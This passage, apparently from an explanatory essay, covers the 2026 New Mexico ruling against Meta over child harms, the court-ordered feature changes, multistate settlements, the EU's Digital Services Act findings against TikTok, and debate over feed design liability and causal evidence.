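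New Mexico's nuisance statute applies only to people who act "knowingly," while the older common law of nuisance has no such requirement. Biedscheid found Meta liable under both. To order future changes, he also had to find that harm was a "highly probable" result of Meta's conduct, and he did. None of these findings required proof that anyone at Meta wanted children to suffer.

Some of the evidence concerned an outcome that surely nobody at Meta had asked for. Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director at the company, testified that "the product is very good at connecting people with interests," and that this includes adults whose interest is little girls. By June 2019 Meta had measured the problem, and an internal document reported that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers," adults who approach children for sex, were teenagers. After that, Meta could no longer say that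 it didn't know about the problem, only that it was working on it.

Biedscheid also thought Meta should not have been surprised that teenagers were misusing its chatbots, because the company had spent much of the trial explaining how often teenagers get around its safety tools.

He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, $420 million of it for treatment, and to change some features for users under 18.

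| Feature | Order for under-18s in New Mexico |
|---|---|
| Push notifications | None at night or in school hours, apart from messages from connected users and urgent alerts |
| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees to show them |
| Time on Facebook and Instagram | No more than 90 hours a month in total |
| Recommending their accounts to adults they aren't connected with | Banned |
| Autoplay and infinite scroll | No change |
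| Design of the ranking algorithms | No change |

The last two rows are surprising because Biedscheid had found that autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendations all contribute to addictive use. He left them alone mainly because changing how Meta presents posts could violate Section 230 and the First Amendment, and because imposing changes on one company could drive its users to competitors that weren't in court. He had earlier held that Section 230 didn't block the case, because the case concerned design and not content. But when deciding the remedy, he found that a feed's design is too closely tied to its content for a judge to rewrite the design.

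He also called the state's proposals for the algorithm "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable." Arvind Narayanan, who testified for the state, had suggested that Meta could give more weight to safety, ask users more often what they value, and measure value over the long run. These are reasonable ideas, but a judge can't easily tell whether a company has complied with them, just as engineers can't easily turn a good intention into a number.

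The ban on recommending minors to unconnected adults avoids the difficulty because it limits what the recommender may do without changing its objective. Anyone with access to the recommendations can check whether the ban is being followed, but limits like this only work for harms that somebody has already noticed.

The New Mexico court order requiring Meta to add child safeguards applies only to children in that state and sets no deadline for the new features, and Meta has said it will appeal (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*).

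### Settlements and a European alternative

A larger trial began in Oakland, California, later in August. Twenty-nine states had sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of designing features to addict children and hiding the harm. About a week into the trial, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). It also accepted safety measures, including a hard cap on daily use. The judge approved the deal with the 29 states the same day (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

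The sum is about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue. Meta presented the agreement as a new industry standard and urged its rivals to adopt similar measures. If they did, that would also solve the competition problem that had worried Biedscheid.

The next Los Angeles trial was due to open in early November, with two teenagers as plaintiffs. Bansal (2026) reports in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* that TikTok, YouTube, Meta and finally Snap settled with them before trial, on confidential terms. Settlements don't establish who was right, so the appeals from the March verdicts will do more to decide whether companies can be liable for the design of a feed.

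European regulators can act without waiting for a lawsuit. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must assess the risks their systems create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. In February 2026 the European Commission announced preliminary findings that TikTok had broken this law. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalized recommender, and said TikTok had not properly assessed how these could harm its users. It also suggested TikTok might have to change the recommender itself. Biedscheid had declined to order Meta to make such a change. TikTok rejected the findings.

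This law comes close to imposing a duty to find out whether a design is harmful, because a company can break the law by failing to look. The Commission doesn't need to prove that the design harmed a particular child, or that anyone at TikTok knew it would.

### Editors and disputed science

Critics of these rulings object that editors also arrange other people's words to keep readers reading. A newspaper puts its most gripping story on the front page, and nobody thinks a reader who can't put it down should be able to sue. If juries can punish companies for feeds that are too absorbing, the companies may respond by removing anything that might upset somebody. The *Patterson* majority took this danger seriously, as did Biedscheid on the question of ranking.

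The objection is strong for a ranking that reflects somebody's judgment about what is worth reading. It is weaker for notifications that wake a 14-year-old at two in the morning, because they would do so whatever their content. It is hardest to assess for a feed whose rankings were learned from clicks. The company can't comfortably claim both that the feed expresses the company's editorial judgment and that nobody chose what it recommends.

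Three of Meta's expert witnesses in New Mexico testified that studies don't definitively establish that social media causes mental health problems. The state relied partly on an analysis by Zachary Ward, who estimated that one in ten of the state's 11- to 17-year-olds had a mental health concern that they wouldn't have had without social media. Ward reviewed the medical literature and used a 2023 survey, adjusting for other factors it recorded. A survey like this can't easily rule out that unhappiness leads teenagers to spend more time on their phones. Another of the state's experts, the psychologist Jean Twenge, cited experiments in which people who gave up or cut down on social media became less lonely and depressed, which is better evidence of cause and effect.

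Ward's estimate also covers social media in general. According to a Pew survey that Meta put in evidence, 73% of American teenagers used YouTube every day, 57% used TikTok and 50% used Instagram. Biedscheid singled out Meta largely because school staff said that Instagram caused them the most trouble. Under the law, he had to find only that Meta had contributed substantially, not that it was the only cause or even the main one. Many children in New Mexico were already vulnerable, but that didn't help Meta, because defendants are legally responsible for the harm they cause even to people who were already vulnerable.

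The critics are right that a verdict can't settle a scientific question, and jurors who already know the outcome may overestimate how easy it was to foresee. But uncertainty doesn't fully excuse a company with a billion users. It can run experiments that outside researchers can't, so it is partly responsible if the evidence is still poor after ten years.

A court can hold a company liable for the design of its feed without finding that the feed has values, just as a jury can hold a carmaker liable for bad brakes without finding values in the car. But the court does have to reject the idea that the tool is neutral and that the danger comes only from whoever is using it. Carmakers are responsible for the brakes they build, including defects they never wanted but could have found. The courts agree with the defenders of neutrality that people are answerable, but they don't accept the advice to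 leave the technology alone. Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay and to change its notifications and like counts.
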